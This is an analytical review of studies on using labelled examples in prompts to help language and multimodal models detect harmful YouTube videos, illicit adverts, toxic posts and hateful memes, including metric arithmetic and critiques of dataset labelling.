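The videos come from a dataset that Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024) describe in *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*. They searched YouTube for 167 keywords linked to harm, added videos from channels with a bad reputation, and sampled 19,422 videos for labelling. Ten trained communication students, a pool of crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo each sorted these videos into harmless ones and six kinds of harm:

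- information harms, such as conspiracy theories and unverified medical treatments
- hate and harassment
- addictive harms, such as promoting drugs or gambling
- clickbait, including get-rich-quick schemes and celebrity gossip
- sexual harms
- physical harms, such as self-injury, dangerous challenges and graphic violence

This is a broad definition of harm. The instructions for GPT-4-Turbo list gameplay as addictive and "Best/easiest hacks" as a typical clickbait title. Without these instructions, a model asked whether a video is "harmful" would probably let many such videos pass.

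Bonagiri and colleagues gave each video the label that at least two of the three labellers had chosen, and tested their models on 3,000 videos, half of them harmful. The models had much less information than the labellers. GPT-4-Turbo had received 14 frames, the thumbnail, the description and the transcript, and the students could play the video. The models under test received only the title and, in some runs, the thumbnail or a caption of it, so they could not reliably identify a harmful video with a bland title and thumbnail.

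### Choosing examples that cover a title

Bonagiri and colleagues chose the examples as a group, using a method from *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Gardner and Singh, 2023). Scoring each stored title separately and taking the top few often selects near-copies. For the request "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow", separate scoring picks requests about meeting Jim tomorrow, none of which shows the model how to look up a manager.

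Coverage-based selection breaks the new text into aspects and gives a set of examples Z the score

S(q, Z) = Σₐ max c(a, d), with the maximum over all d in Z

Here q is the new text, a stands for each of its aspects in turn, and c(a, d) measures how well example d covers aspect a. Only the best match for each aspect counts, so a second near-copy adds almost nothing. The algorithm starts with the highest-scoring example, then repeatedly adds the example that raises the total most. When no example raises the total, it starts a new set, and it continues until it has enough examples.

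Suppose the burnt cake were the thumbnail of a video titled "Lock up whoever baked this". The title has two main aspects, baking and the call for prison. With invented coverage scores, three stored titles might compare like this:

| Stored title | Baking | Prison | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| My worst cake ever | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Five baking fails | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Lock up these judges | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

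Separate scoring would pick the two baking titles, which together score only 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Coverage picks the first and third titles, which score 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. These examples cover both aspects, but their labels may still be a poor guide. If the labellers marked the video about judges as harmful, the model still has to distinguish it from a joke about a cake.

What counts as an aspect depends on the similarity score, and the study tried three. BM25, a formula from search engines, looks for shared terms, which can be words or short runs of words:

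BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d)(k + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k(1 − b + b|d|/L) )

The sum runs over the terms t of the new title. IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer terms, f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in the stored title d, |d| is the length of d, and L is the average length. Bonagiri and colleagues set k to 1.5 and b to 0.75. In a title of average length, a term that occurs once then adds 1 × IDF(t), a term that occurs twice adds 1.43 × IDF(t), and a term adds less than 2.5 × IDF(t) however many times it occurs. BM25 misses paraphrases, so "slots" doesn't match "casino".

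Cosine similarity can catch paraphrases, but it represents the whole title with a single embedding, and one topic may drown out another. BERTScore recall uses a separate embedding for each word, computed in context:

R(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, dⱼ)

For each word qᵢ of the new title, the formula takes the similarity to the closest word dⱼ in the stored title, then adds up these similarities. It is a recall measure because a word of the new title without a good match lowers the score, while extra words in the stored title do not.

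The study describes all three scores as comparing text. The algorithm picks titles by their wording, and the thumbnails come with them, so these experiments don't test retrieval by image.

### From 70 to 80 percent

Examples raised accuracy for all four text-only models, though by very different amounts. The table shows each model's share of correct verdicts, and the results with examples use that model's best setting.

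| | Title, no examples | Title, with examples | Title and caption, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 79% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 78% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama2-13B | 69% | 71% | 70% |

The two OpenAI models gained eight to ten points and Llama2 only two. (Another table in the study's appendix puts Llama2 at 77 percent with examples, without explaining the difference.)

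GPT-4o-mini with the thumbnail itself in the prompt scored 70 percent without examples, 79 percent with 8, 10 or 12 examples, and 80 percent with 14. The ten-point gain amounts to 300 more correct verdicts on 3,000 videos, far more than chance would produce. The thumbnail added only about one point without examples and two points with 14, and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

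In the runs with 14 examples chosen by BERTScore recall, GPT-4o-mini scored 78.1 percent on titles alone and 73.7 percent when captions were added in place of the pictures. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that the captions missed subtle signs of harm. That would explain why the captions didn't help, but not why they lowered the score. More likely, they distracted the model, or the selector if it compared captions as well as titles. Captions from a second program, Qwen-VL, recovered about two of the lost points.

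Other multimodal models scored at or just above the 50 percent expected from guessing. OpenFlamingo, which was built to accept examples with images, scored 50 percent in its nominally zero-shot run and with 8 examples, and 54 percent with 14. LLaVA scored 54 percent without examples and couldn't take any. A model that accepts images and examples may be unable to use them, though both of these models are now old and weak.

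The number of examples hardly mattered between 8 and 14. Given only titles, GPT-4o-mini reached 78.2 percent accuracy with 8 examples and 78.1 percent with 14. Bonagiri and colleagues think this is because a title is short and eight examples already cover its aspects. They didn't test fewer than eight, so two or three might have been enough.

The OpenAI models did better when the most similar example came last, while Mistral and Llama2 did better when the examples stayed in the order they were selected. Forcing equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples generally lowered accuracy.

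Results on two text-only datasets are less consistent. On a set of hate speech posts, eight examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 77 to 94 percent but left GPT-3.5's at about 92. The older model's score without examples suggests that GPT-4o-mini could already recognise hate speech but applied a different threshold from the annotators until it saw some of their labels. On the Jigsaw set of toxic comments, one table in the study shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy falling from 75 to 73 percent with examples, and another shows it rising from 71 to 89. Until someone explains the conflict, the Jigsaw results aren't evidence that examples help or hurt.

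### Where the ten points might come from

The labellers defined harm broadly, so the examples may have helped only by making up for the vague text-only prompt. Bonagiri and colleagues added definitions of all six harms, but only to prompts that already contained examples. Accuracy rose by 0.37 points with 8 examples and 0.17 points with 14, and they conclude that concise prompts may be better. It may instead be that examples and definitions give the model much the same information, so adding one to the other helps little. In that case, definitions alone might have closed much of the gap without any labelled videos. Bonagiri and colleagues report no test of definitions without examples, which would settle the question.

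The thumbnail runs are evidence that vague prompts don't explain the whole gain from examples. Their prompt listed several kinds of harm, and eight examples still added nine points. But the list leaves out misinformation and hate speech, which make up about a third of the harmful labels in the dataset. The details of this run are also unclear, because the few-shot prompt in the appendix is identical to the zero-shot prompt and has no place for examples.

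Bonagiri and colleagues compared the three similarity scores with one another and with zero-shot prompting, but not with random examples, so their results don't show whether similarity itself raised accuracy. Random examples don't always do worse. When Gupta and colleagues had a small model classify film reviews as positive or negative, it got 86.9 percent right with eight random examples, 81.9 percent with examples chosen by cosine similarity, and 90.9 percent with examples chosen by BERTScore recall. When the examples were chosen as a group by BERTScore recall, accuracy fell to 61.5 percent. A verdict of harmful or harmless has only one part, whereas group selection did well on tasks where the answer has several, like the calendar request. In one such test, it raised accuracy from 12 percent with cosine similarity to 61 percent.

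Accuracy fell when the selector was forced to choose a balanced set of examples, which is some indirect evidence that similarity matters. If the examples only taught the model what "harmful" means, a balanced set should work at least as well as any other. But when the selector chooses freely, the mix of labels also provides a clue, which forced balance removes. For example, six harmful examples out of eight suggest that the new video is harmful too.

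The labels of similar videos may be unusually good clues in this dataset because of how Jo and colleagues gathered it. A single keyword search could supply hundreds of videos, and many others came from a short list of channels. A gambling channel's videos tend to have similar titles and get the same label. The design that Bonagiri and colleagues describe doesn't exclude a channel's other videos from the store of examples when one of its videos is tested. The same method would help less on a platform where similar posts often deserve different labels.

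The labels raise a separate problem, because GPT-4-Turbo cast one of the three votes that decided them. The trained students matched the final labels on 91.0 percent of videos, and the crowdworkers' majority matched them on 61.2 percent. With three voters and two possible labels, at most one voter can be outvoted on each video. The students were outvoted on 9.0 percent of videos and the crowd on 38.8 percent, so the two groups disagreed on about 48 percent, and GPT-4-Turbo decided all of those. (The study's appendix says that the researchers kept only videos on which students and crowd agreed, but then both groups would have matched the final labels on every video.) GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, therefore decided many of the labels in GPT-4o-mini's example prompts and many of the labels used to score it. Some of the gain could come from GPT-4o-mini learning to reproduce GPT-4-Turbo's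 judgments.

For the same reason, the students' 91 percent doesn't measure human skill, and it doesn't support the study's conclusion that models can come near expert performance. Even at face value, 80 percent is well short of 91. Jo and colleagues found that two students judging the same video agreed 88 percent of the time. But most of the videos were harmful, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.37. An alternative measure less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.72.

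Half of the test videos are harmful, so the 80 percent figure is a poor guide to how many flags would be correct at a realistic base rate. That would depend on how the model treats ordinary harmless videos, which the dataset lacks. Its harmless videos came from searches for harmful ones, and many are borderline. When Jo and colleagues ran GPT-4o without examples on such material, it passed only 49 percent of the videos that the students had judged harmless, compared with 98 percent of tutorials, nature walks and other plainly innocent videos.

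### Random examples and unfamiliar adverts

Two later studies from one research group did include random examples. Both tested small open models on text alone, so they apply to the YouTube result only by analogy.

In *Seeing the Unseen* (March 2026), Wu, Guo and Mi tested models on adverts for illegal goods and services in Twitter posts and search results. With Mistral-7B, examples chosen by BM25 or cosine similarity beat random ones at nearly every prompt length. When the model only had to label content illicit or benign, the lead was largest with up to eight examples and smaller with 32. When it had to name one of 12 illicit categories, the lead persisted. Bonagiri and colleagues used 8 to 14 examples, roughly the range where similarity helped in this test, so it probably helped somewhat on YouTube too.

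When Wu and colleagues removed the labels from a prompt with 32 examples, the share of benign texts wrongly flagged rose from 8 to 42 percent, and the model did worse than with no examples. The order of the examples mattered mainly in short prompts. When the same eight examples were reshuffled, F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.006 for 64 examples. Placing all the illicit examples last made the model flag more benign texts.

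The headline claim that examples match fine-tuning with 22 times fewer labels counts only the labels in a single prompt. With 200 examples in the prompt, Mistral reached an F1 of 0.943, compared with at most 0.952 after fine-tuning on 4,480 labelled texts (4,480 / 200 = 22.4). But the system retrieves a new set of 200 for every text, apparently from the same 4,480, and somebody has to label all of them first. The figure of eight examples for YouTube leaves out the same kind of labelling work. Random examples are the fairer comparison because one small set can serve every text. With 32 to 64 of them, Mistral did about as well as after fine-tuning on 280 to 560 labelled texts, so it still needed considerably fewer labels.

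An operator with a store of past cases also needs to know how well the model handles a new kind of violation. Wu and colleagues built prompts from 64 random examples, half of them benign, leaving out one illicit category at a time, and tested the model only on the omitted category. The table shows the share of illicit texts the model caught in seven of the 12 categories.

| | No examples | Examples from other categories | Examples from this category too |
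|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Fraud | 51% | 88% | 94% |
| Data theft | 69% | 92% | 96% |
| Gambling | 60% | 67% | 80% |
| Surrogacy | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| Money laundering | 85% | 76% | 91% |
| Illegal advertising | 73% | 63% | 92% |

Leaving a category out of the examples lowered the rate by less than six points in seven of the 12 categories. With examples of adverts for drugs and stolen data, the model apparently needs little further help to recognise fraud. Surrogacy adverts look different from the rest. Examples from other categories barely changed the rate for them, while a few surrogacy examples raised it from 76 to 99 percent. For money laundering, illegal advertising and pornography, examples from other categories gave worse results than no examples, perhaps because the model treated them as a full list of what to flag.

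These figures measure only recall, and the share of benign texts wrongly flagged also rose, from 12 percent without examples to 16 percent with them. That four-point increase can't account for the rise in fraud recall from 51 to 88 percent, but it would add many wrong flags in an ordinary stream of posts. The method's precision was 0.91 on a balanced set of Twitter and search texts, but it fell to 0.69 on unfiltered Twitter posts, where recall was 0.92.

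### Filters that users set themselves

In November 2025, Zhang, Zhang and Mi asked in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* whether examples could let each user decide what to filter. They grouped toxic comments, spam text messages and negative film reviews under a single "harmful" label and tried several ways of choosing examples. Random examples worked better in long prompts. Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 0.918 with 192 random examples, while its best score with semantically similar ones, balanced between harmful and benign, was 0.863. Mistral and Qwen showed the same pattern. In short prompts, similar examples worked better, as they did with the illicit adverts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than similarity when the prompt has room for many examples.

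On spam alone, similar examples did best, provided the prompt held equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. Without that balance, results were unstable, especially for Llama. This is the reverse of the YouTube finding, possibly because only 13 percent of the stored messages were spam, so an unbalanced prompt could easily contain no spam. But unbalanced retrieval also hurt Llama on toxic comments, where the stored comments were evenly split, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

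Definitions helped more here than on YouTube. Adding them to the 192 random examples raised Llama's F1 from 0.918 to 0.934, mainly by reducing wrong flags. When one label covers content as different as spam and a gloomy film review, examples alone may not show the limits of that label.

Zhang and colleagues removed all toxic comments from the store of examples to simulate a user who wants to block something new. Llama still caught more than 98 percent of toxic comments once the prompt included enough examples of spam and negative reviews. Adding one or two toxic examples helped only when the prompt had few other examples. This is a weak test of novelty, because any language model has already learned that abuse is generally considered harmful.

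Unblocking is harder because the user's wishes contradict what the model has learned. Zhang and colleagues relabelled a few toxic comments as benign and checked whether the model would let others through. One or two relabelled comments were enough in a short prompt, but their effect faded as examples of other harms were added, and reliable results required at least four. With eight, plus a sentence defining toxicity as acceptable, the model let through about 99 percent of toxic comments even when the prompt contained 128 other examples. Its filtering of spam and negative reviews didn't suffer. A handful of examples can therefore override a model's default, which is useful to a user with unusual tastes but also means that a few mislabelled examples in a prompt could do real damage.

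A user may also want to block variations of one text. To test this, the researchers altered harmful texts by changing up to half of the words. Without the original in the prompt, the model caught 93 percent of the most heavily altered toxic texts and 85 percent of the negative ones. Including a single altered copy as an example raised both rates above 99 percent. For spam, adding more copies lowered the detection rate, which fell below 90 percent with four heavily altered ones.

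All these tests used tidy public datasets. Zhang and colleagues also labelled 3,000 posts from Mastodon, a decentralised social network, and gave Llama 48 random examples in three versions:

| Examples in the prompt | Precision | Recall | Benign posts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, labels only | 0.72 | 0.88 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Mastodon, labels only | 0.71 | 0.84 | 22% | 0.77 |
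| Mastodon, labels and reasons | 0.97 | 0.80 | 2% | 0.88 |

Examples from the platform worked slightly worse than examples from elsewhere until each came with a reason for its label. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, wrote these reasons after being given the correct label. A label alone on a post about a bad cake doesn't show whether the insult, the named user or the swearing decided the case, but a reason would. The new format also had Llama write its own reason before each verdict. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that change separately, so the drop in wrong flags from 22 to 2 percent may be due as much to Llama's own reasoning as to the reasons in the examples.

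## Hateful memes, where examples in the prompt barely helped

On YouTube, where labelled examples helped, videos with similar titles probably tended to have the same label. Similarity is a much worse guide to the label in the best-known collection of hateful memes, because its designers paired hateful memes with harmless near-copies. Four labelled examples in the prompt didn't make the best of three small models better at telling the hateful memes from the harmless ones. On other meme collections, examples changed many verdicts, but often just by making the model flag more memes.

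### Memes designed to defeat shortcuts

Facebook AI released the collection in 2020 for a competition that drew 3,173 participants. A model could do well on ordinary memes by reacting to words alone, such as a slur, or to pictures alone. To prevent this, as *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) explains, the designers looked for ways to make each hateful meme harmless by changing only its image or only its text. They call the resulting memes benign confounders.

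A photo of a burnt cake with the caption "This is how you turned out" is a mild example, mean rather than hateful. The same photo is harmless with the caption "Left in the oven too long", and the original caption is harmless under a photo of a smiling graduate. A program that uses only captions can't tell the mean meme from the graduate one, and a program that uses only pictures can't tell the two cake memes apart, so each will get at least one of the three memes wrong.

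The confounder that keeps the picture seems to be the more common kind. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) found that the designers had made most hateful memes harmless simply by replacing the caption with a description of the image. (Papers use the term "image confounder" in opposite senses, some for a meme that keeps the picture and others for one that replaces it.)

*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes the dataset as 40 percent memes that are hateful only through the combination of picture and text, 10 percent that are hateful through one of them alone, 40 percent confounders and 10 percent random harmless memes. By that count half the memes are hateful, which matches the test set of 1,000 memes but not the training set, where 36 percent are hateful. The design made the task hard for models, at least at first. *Detecting Hate Speech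 in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), by the team that came third, cites an accuracy of 64.7 percent for the best methods of the time, well below human accuracy.

### When the nearest meme has the wrong label

Confounders are also a problem for retrieval. Suppose an operator measures the similarity of pictures and captions separately and gives them equal weight:

s(q, d) = 0.5 × image similarity + 0.5 × text similarity

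The meme under review, q, is the burnt cake with "This is how you turned out". With invented similarities, five stored memes might compare like this:

| Stored meme | Label | Image | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same burnt cake, "Left in the oven too long" | acceptable | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Smiling graduate, "This is how you turned out" | acceptable | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Rotten apple, "And this is you" | mean | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
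| Crumpled shirt, "Made me think of you" | mean | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Flat tyre, "You, in one picture" | mean | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Both confounders rank above every meme with the correct label. With two examples, the prompt would contain only acceptable memes. With three, a neighbour vote would still label the mean meme acceptable, two to one. The rotten apple makes the same joke as the meme under review, but it shares neither the picture nor the exact words. Its two similarities add up to 1.05, and it would need more than 1.30 to rank above the other cake.

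Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because at least one of the harmless memes ranks first at every weighting. If the picture counts for 80 percent, the other cake scores 0.86 and the apple 0.48. If the caption counts for 80 percent, the graduate scores 0.84 and the apple 0.57.

Real embeddings have the same weakness. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined HateCLIPper, a classifier trained on hateful memes. It gave a hateful meme and its confounder very similar embeddings and classified the hateful one as benign. To fix this, the researchers retrained the similarity measure.

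A confounder can mislead a retrieval system only if it is in the set of examples the system searches. In the challenge data, a test meme's confounders may be in the test set too, where the system can't retrieve them. The risk is probably greater on a real platform, because people reuse popular pictures with many different captions. Even then, a retrieved meme with the opposite label can help a multimodal model that compares the two captions, because it shows how the caption changes the label, but it suggests the wrong label to a model that mainly matches pictures.

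### Four examples on six collections

Much of the evidence on whether examples help models detect hateful memes comes from *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They tested three small open models, with no examples in the prompt and with four, on the Hateful Memes data and five other datasets: HarMeme (memes about COVID-19), Harm-P (US politics), MAMI (misogyny), MultiOFF (offensive memes from social media) and PrideMM (LGBTQ+ themes).

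The table shows percentage scores without examples and then with four, using accuracy for the first three collections and F1 for the others. The last column gives the score for treating every meme the same way, calculated from the proportion of each label in the test set. For accuracy, this means always choosing the more common label, and for F1 it means flagging every meme.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Same verdict for all |
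|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes, accuracy | 57.6 → 57.2 | 54.2 → 59.1 | 63.2 → 63.8 | 50.0 |
| HarMeme, accuracy | 48.6 → 59.6 | 56.7 → 65.8 | 64.1 → 67.2 | 65.0 |
| MAMI, accuracy | 58.3 → 62.7 | 51.0 → 58.8 | 58.5 → 66.1 | 50.0 |
| Harm-P, F1 | 46.4 → 52.2 | 21.8 → 51.6 | 22.9 → 65.2 | 67.8 |
| MultiOFF, F1 | 51.7 → 56.0 | 36.3 → 44.9 | 35.9 → 54.7 | 56.0 |
| PrideMM, F1 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 53.3 → 54.3 | 62.9 → 56.6 | 65.5 |

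Mei and colleagues conclude that examples in the prompt don't benefit meme classification. Most of the scores went up with examples, but none of the nine F1 scores beat the score from flagging every meme. On HarMeme, two of the three models with examples scored slightly above a program that never flags anything, and LLaVA stayed below it. Fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B on the Hateful Memes training set gave it an accuracy of 78.6 percent, about 15 points higher than with four examples in the prompt.

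On Hateful Memes, Qwen2-VL-7B's AUC was 71.9 without examples and 71.5 with them, so the examples did not improve its ability to rank hateful memes above harmless ones. HarMeme was the exception: the same model's AUC rose from 64.8 to 71.5, the study's best evidence that examples can teach a model something about memes. HarMeme has only 354 test memes, so each of its two AUCs has a margin of error of about six points, but the difference between them is somewhat more certain because both come from the same memes.

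The labels may explain why HarMeme differs. Its annotators sorted memes into harmless, partially harmful and very harmful, and Mei and colleagues merged the last two. The line between harmless and partially harmful is hard to infer without examples, and a few labelled memes indicate roughly where the annotators drew it.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the labels in Hateful Memes are no easier to guess than those in HarMeme. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025) relabelled memes from five collections under one broad definition of harm, which also covers vulgar and antagonistic content. This changed about 37 percent of the labels in HarMeme and 36 percent of those in Hateful Memes. The confounders may explain the remaining difference. If a verdict depends on how a particular picture combines with a particular caption, four other memes in the prompt are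 little help in reaching it.

### How F1 can triple while accuracy stands still

On Harm-P, four examples raised Qwen2-VL-7B's F1 from 22.9 to 65.2, while its accuracy went from 55.5 to 55.6 percent. The easiest way to see how is to write F1 in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

The missed and wrongly flagged memes together are simply all the errors. Harm-P has 355 test memes, so an accuracy of 55.5 percent means about 158 errors, with or without examples. An F1 of 0.229 then requires about 24 caught memes, and an F1 of 0.652 requires about 148. The rest follows from the published make-up of the test set, 182 harmful memes and 173 harmless ones:

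| Qwen2-VL-7B on Harm-P | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful memes caught | 24 | 148 |
| Harmful memes missed | 158 | 34 |
| Harmless memes passed | 173 | 49 |
| Harmless memes wrongly flagged | 0 | 124 |
| Correct verdicts | 197 | 197 |

Without examples, the model flagged almost nothing. With four examples, it caught 124 more harmful memes but wrongly flagged 124 more harmless ones, so its accuracy didn't change. F1 doesn't count harmless memes that the model correctly passes, so the extra catches raised it more than the extra false flags lowered it.

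Mei and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better balance between precision and recall, which is accurate but generous. With examples, the average of the shares of harmful memes caught and harmless memes passed fell from 0.57 to 0.55, so the model separated the two groups no better than before. Where violations are rare, an operator would much prefer the version without examples, which misses most harmful memes but flags very few harmless ones.

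LLaVA's result on MultiOFF is more extreme. Its F1 rose from 51.7 to 56.0 while its accuracy fell from 59.6 to 38.9 percent. Flagging all 149 memes would produce exactly those final scores if 58 were hateful, so LLaVA evidently flagged everything when given four examples. The study lists 58 memes as benign and 91 as hateful, but those counts must be swapped. If the Harm-P counts are swapped too, nine memes in each column of the table above move from "missed" to "wrongly flagged", and the tradeoff between catches and wrong flags stays the same.

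### A threshold in the wrong place

The same effect was more useful on MAMI, where four examples raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by almost eight points, although its AUC fell from 76.2 to 73.4. The model classified more memes correctly but ranked them slightly less well, which is possible if its threshold was badly placed to begin with.

A rough calculation shows how much a threshold can cost. Suppose the scores of hateful and harmless memes follow two bell curves of equal width, and each group makes up half the test set. The best accuracy that any threshold can reach is then

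best accuracy = Φ( z(AUC) / √2 )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. An AUC of 0.762 gives z = 0.713, and Φ(0.504) = 0.69. The assumption about bell curves is only a convenience, but the results are suggestive:

| Qwen2-VL-7B | AUC | Best possible accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI, no examples | 76.2 | 69 | 58.5 |
| MAMI, four examples | 73.4 | 67 | 66.1 |
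| Hateful Memes, no examples | 71.9 | 66 | 63.2 |
| Hateful Memes, four examples | 71.5 | 66 | 63.8 |

Without examples, the model's score on MAMI was about ten points below the best that any threshold on its ranking could give, and adding examples closed nearly all of that gap. On Hateful Memes, it started within three points of its best possible score, so a better threshold could add little. This would explain why the same four-example method seems to help on MAMI but not on Hateful Memes.

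It also suggests that an operator who can read the model's probabilities could leave the prompt alone and set the threshold τ with a modest number of labelled memes, which would be cheaper. On MAMI, that might have given about 69 percent, more than the examples achieved. But Mei and colleagues couldn't get GPT-4o's probabilities, so they report no AUC for it. With such a model, examples or a reworded prompt may be the only ways to shift the verdicts.

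### More examples, and which ones

Mei and colleagues also varied the number of examples and found that adding more didn't reliably improve the results. They note that the LOREHM paper, which describes an agent-based meme detection system, reported the same. Fine-tuning the model on a different meme collection first didn't help either. With four examples from HarMeme, Qwen2-VL-7B reached an AUC of 71.5 on that dataset without fine-tuning, but only 67.2 after fine-tuning on Hateful Memes.

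The models may be part of the reason the examples barely helped. LLaVA-1.5's developers didn't train it to take examples with images, so the researchers used another team's workaround. The two Qwen models received each example as an earlier exchange in a conversation, the format their developers recommend.

The meaning of the result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the four examples. In the latest version of the study, they report only that the examples came from the training split of the collection under test, not whether they drew them at random or picked them for their similarity to the meme under review. The retrieval in the title refers to other parts of their system, which retrieve memes to train its similarity measure and for a neighbour vote.

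In this study, four labelled memes barely helped three small models, but it is unclear whether four similar memes would help more or less. The cake example is a reason to expect similar memes to cause problems, but Mei and colleagues didn't set out to test that. The closest direct comparison is in *Bridging Modalities* (2024), where retrieved and random examples gave results within a few points of each other, but those examples were texts rather than memes.

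### Do stronger models change the picture?

Zero-shot scores on Hateful Memes have risen with newer models. In 2023, Mei and colleagues listed AUCs between 46.4 and 59.4 for the large multimodal models of the day, including one with 80 billion parameters. Qwen2-VL-7B, released in 2024 and less than a tenth of that size, reached 71.9. Using a better model therefore raised the score by at least 12 points, while adding four examples to the prompt did not improve it.

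GPT-4o, a much larger model from the same year, had mixed results with a prompt tailored to each collection and no examples. It scored 79.4 percent on MAMI, 13 points above Qwen2-VL-7B with four examples, and 72.9 percent on HarMeme. Its F1 on PrideMM was 73.7, clearly better than flagging everything. On Harm-P its F1 was only 64.5, still worse than flagging everything, and on MultiOFF it was 58.1, barely better.

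On Hateful Memes, GPT-4o got 71.3 percent right with the tailored prompt and 66.4 percent with a general one. Rewording the instructions made a difference of about five points, which is close to the largest gain from examples on that collection and far more than Qwen2-VL-7B's gain of 0.6. This fits the relabelling by Gu and colleagues. If all their changes reversed a verdict, a model that applied their definition of harm perfectly would match only 64 percent of the original Hateful Memes labels. A low zero-shot score may therefore partly reflect a reasonable but different standard for what to flag, rather than weak understanding.

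Newer models also do badly on memes made to be unfamiliar. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, May 2026) introduced 5,000 memes built from 500 templates. Each template uses one of 25 devices, such as a disguised slur or a cheerful caption on a cruel picture, and appears in ten versions that differ only in the group they target. Some templates are harmless, including ones that respond to hate speech. The models tested include Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL-3.5 and GPT-5-mini.

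Zero-shot prompting has a macro F1 of 46 to 47 in the study's summary of methods. Two-thirds of the memes are hateful, so a program that flagged them all would get 40. Adding 32 labelled memes to the prompt, apparently drawn at random, raised the score by two or three points, to between 48 and 50. It also increased the input 28-fold, from 756 to 21,268 tokens per meme, and the estimated memory from 7.0 to 17.4 gigabytes.

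Labelled memes did help a lot when Bhaskar and colleagues used them for training instead of putting them in the prompt. They left the model's own parameters alone and learned one small vector per layer to add to its internal state. They trained the vectors so that the model would both reproduce the output it gives with 32 examples in the prompt and give the correct label. With 500 labelled memes, macro F1 rose to between 72 and 75. The 32-example prompt never scored above 50, so most of the gain presumably comes from training on the correct labels. But a common form of lightweight fine-tuning on the same 500 memes brought no improvement, which makes it hard to say why the vectors worked so well. Still, the result suggests that the models can learn much of what they need to classify these memes, and that putting 32 bare labels in a prompt is a poor way to teach it.

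One possible reason is that labeled examples leave out the guidance human reviewers get. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that reviewers are trained with a manual that lists the kinds of attack and the protected groups, rather than with memes marked only hateful or benign. Asking a model to explain itself before its verdict doesn't make up for the missing manual. Such systems have done worse than plain fine-tuning, and their explanations often name the wrong target or rule. The Mastodon test is consistent with this reason, since examples there worked far better once each came with a reason for its label.

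These results don't show whether a few well-chosen memes would help a leading model of late 2026. Research on the question has lagged behind the models, and even *Beyond Accuracy*, from August 2026, tests models such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which date from 2024. A stronger model makes fewer errors zero-shot, so examples have less to correct, but it may also be better at noticing that two memes with the same picture have different labels because of their captions.

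## What a multimodal model takes from an example

A model can learn from two memes with the same picture and opposite labels only if it identifies why the labels differ. But examples can also improve a model's score in cruder ways. The three examples retrieved for the burnt-cake post were two jokes about bad cooking, labelled acceptable, and an insult to a named user, labelled rude. From these, the model could learn that jokes about food are acceptable and insults aimed at a person are not. It could learn only which labels exist and that "acceptable" is more common. Or it could copy the most common label among the retrieved posts. The verdict would be "acceptable" in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which one the model did.

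### Tampering with the examples

Researchers try to separate these explanations by changing the examples and checking what happens to accuracy. In idealised form, the predictions are:

| Change to the examples | Model learns a rule | Model learns format and label frequencies | Model copies labels of similar posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle their labels | Worse | No change | Worse if it copies the closest post, no change if it counts labels |
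| Replace their labels with random ones from the store | Worse | Little change | Worse |
| Remove their images | Worse, if images matter to the rule | No change | Little change if it counts labels |
| Reorder them | No change | No change | Changes if it copies the last one |

Shuffling the labels in the cake prompt keeps two "acceptable" and one "rude" but attaches them to different posts. A model that counts labels would give the same verdict as before, while a model that infers a rule from the examples would infer a misleading one. A model that has already learned the task may ignore wrong labels. A real model may well do some of all three.

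### Counting the labels worked about as well

Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues ran several of these tests in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024), mainly on IDEFICS 9B, an open model of that period. They used twelve datasets, including Hateful Memes, and gave the model no instructions, so it had to infer each task from the examples. To find similar examples, they added the image similarity to the text similarity.

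They then compared the model with a neighbour vote over the same examples, in which each label gets the score

score(label) = Σ e^similarity, summed over the examples with that label

and the highest score wins. With the similarities invented earlier for the cake post, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.85, the three examples get weights of 2.48, 2.41 and 2.34. "Acceptable" beats "rude" by 4.82 to 2.41. The weights are so close together that this is nearly a plain majority vote.

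On classification tasks, the model with similar examples did about as well as the vote. The appendix to *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* gives these accuracies for Hateful Memes:

| Number of similar examples | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | 63.0% | 63.4% | 62.4% | 60.2% |
| Model, examples without their images | 60.1% | 62.8% | 64.6% | 65.1% |

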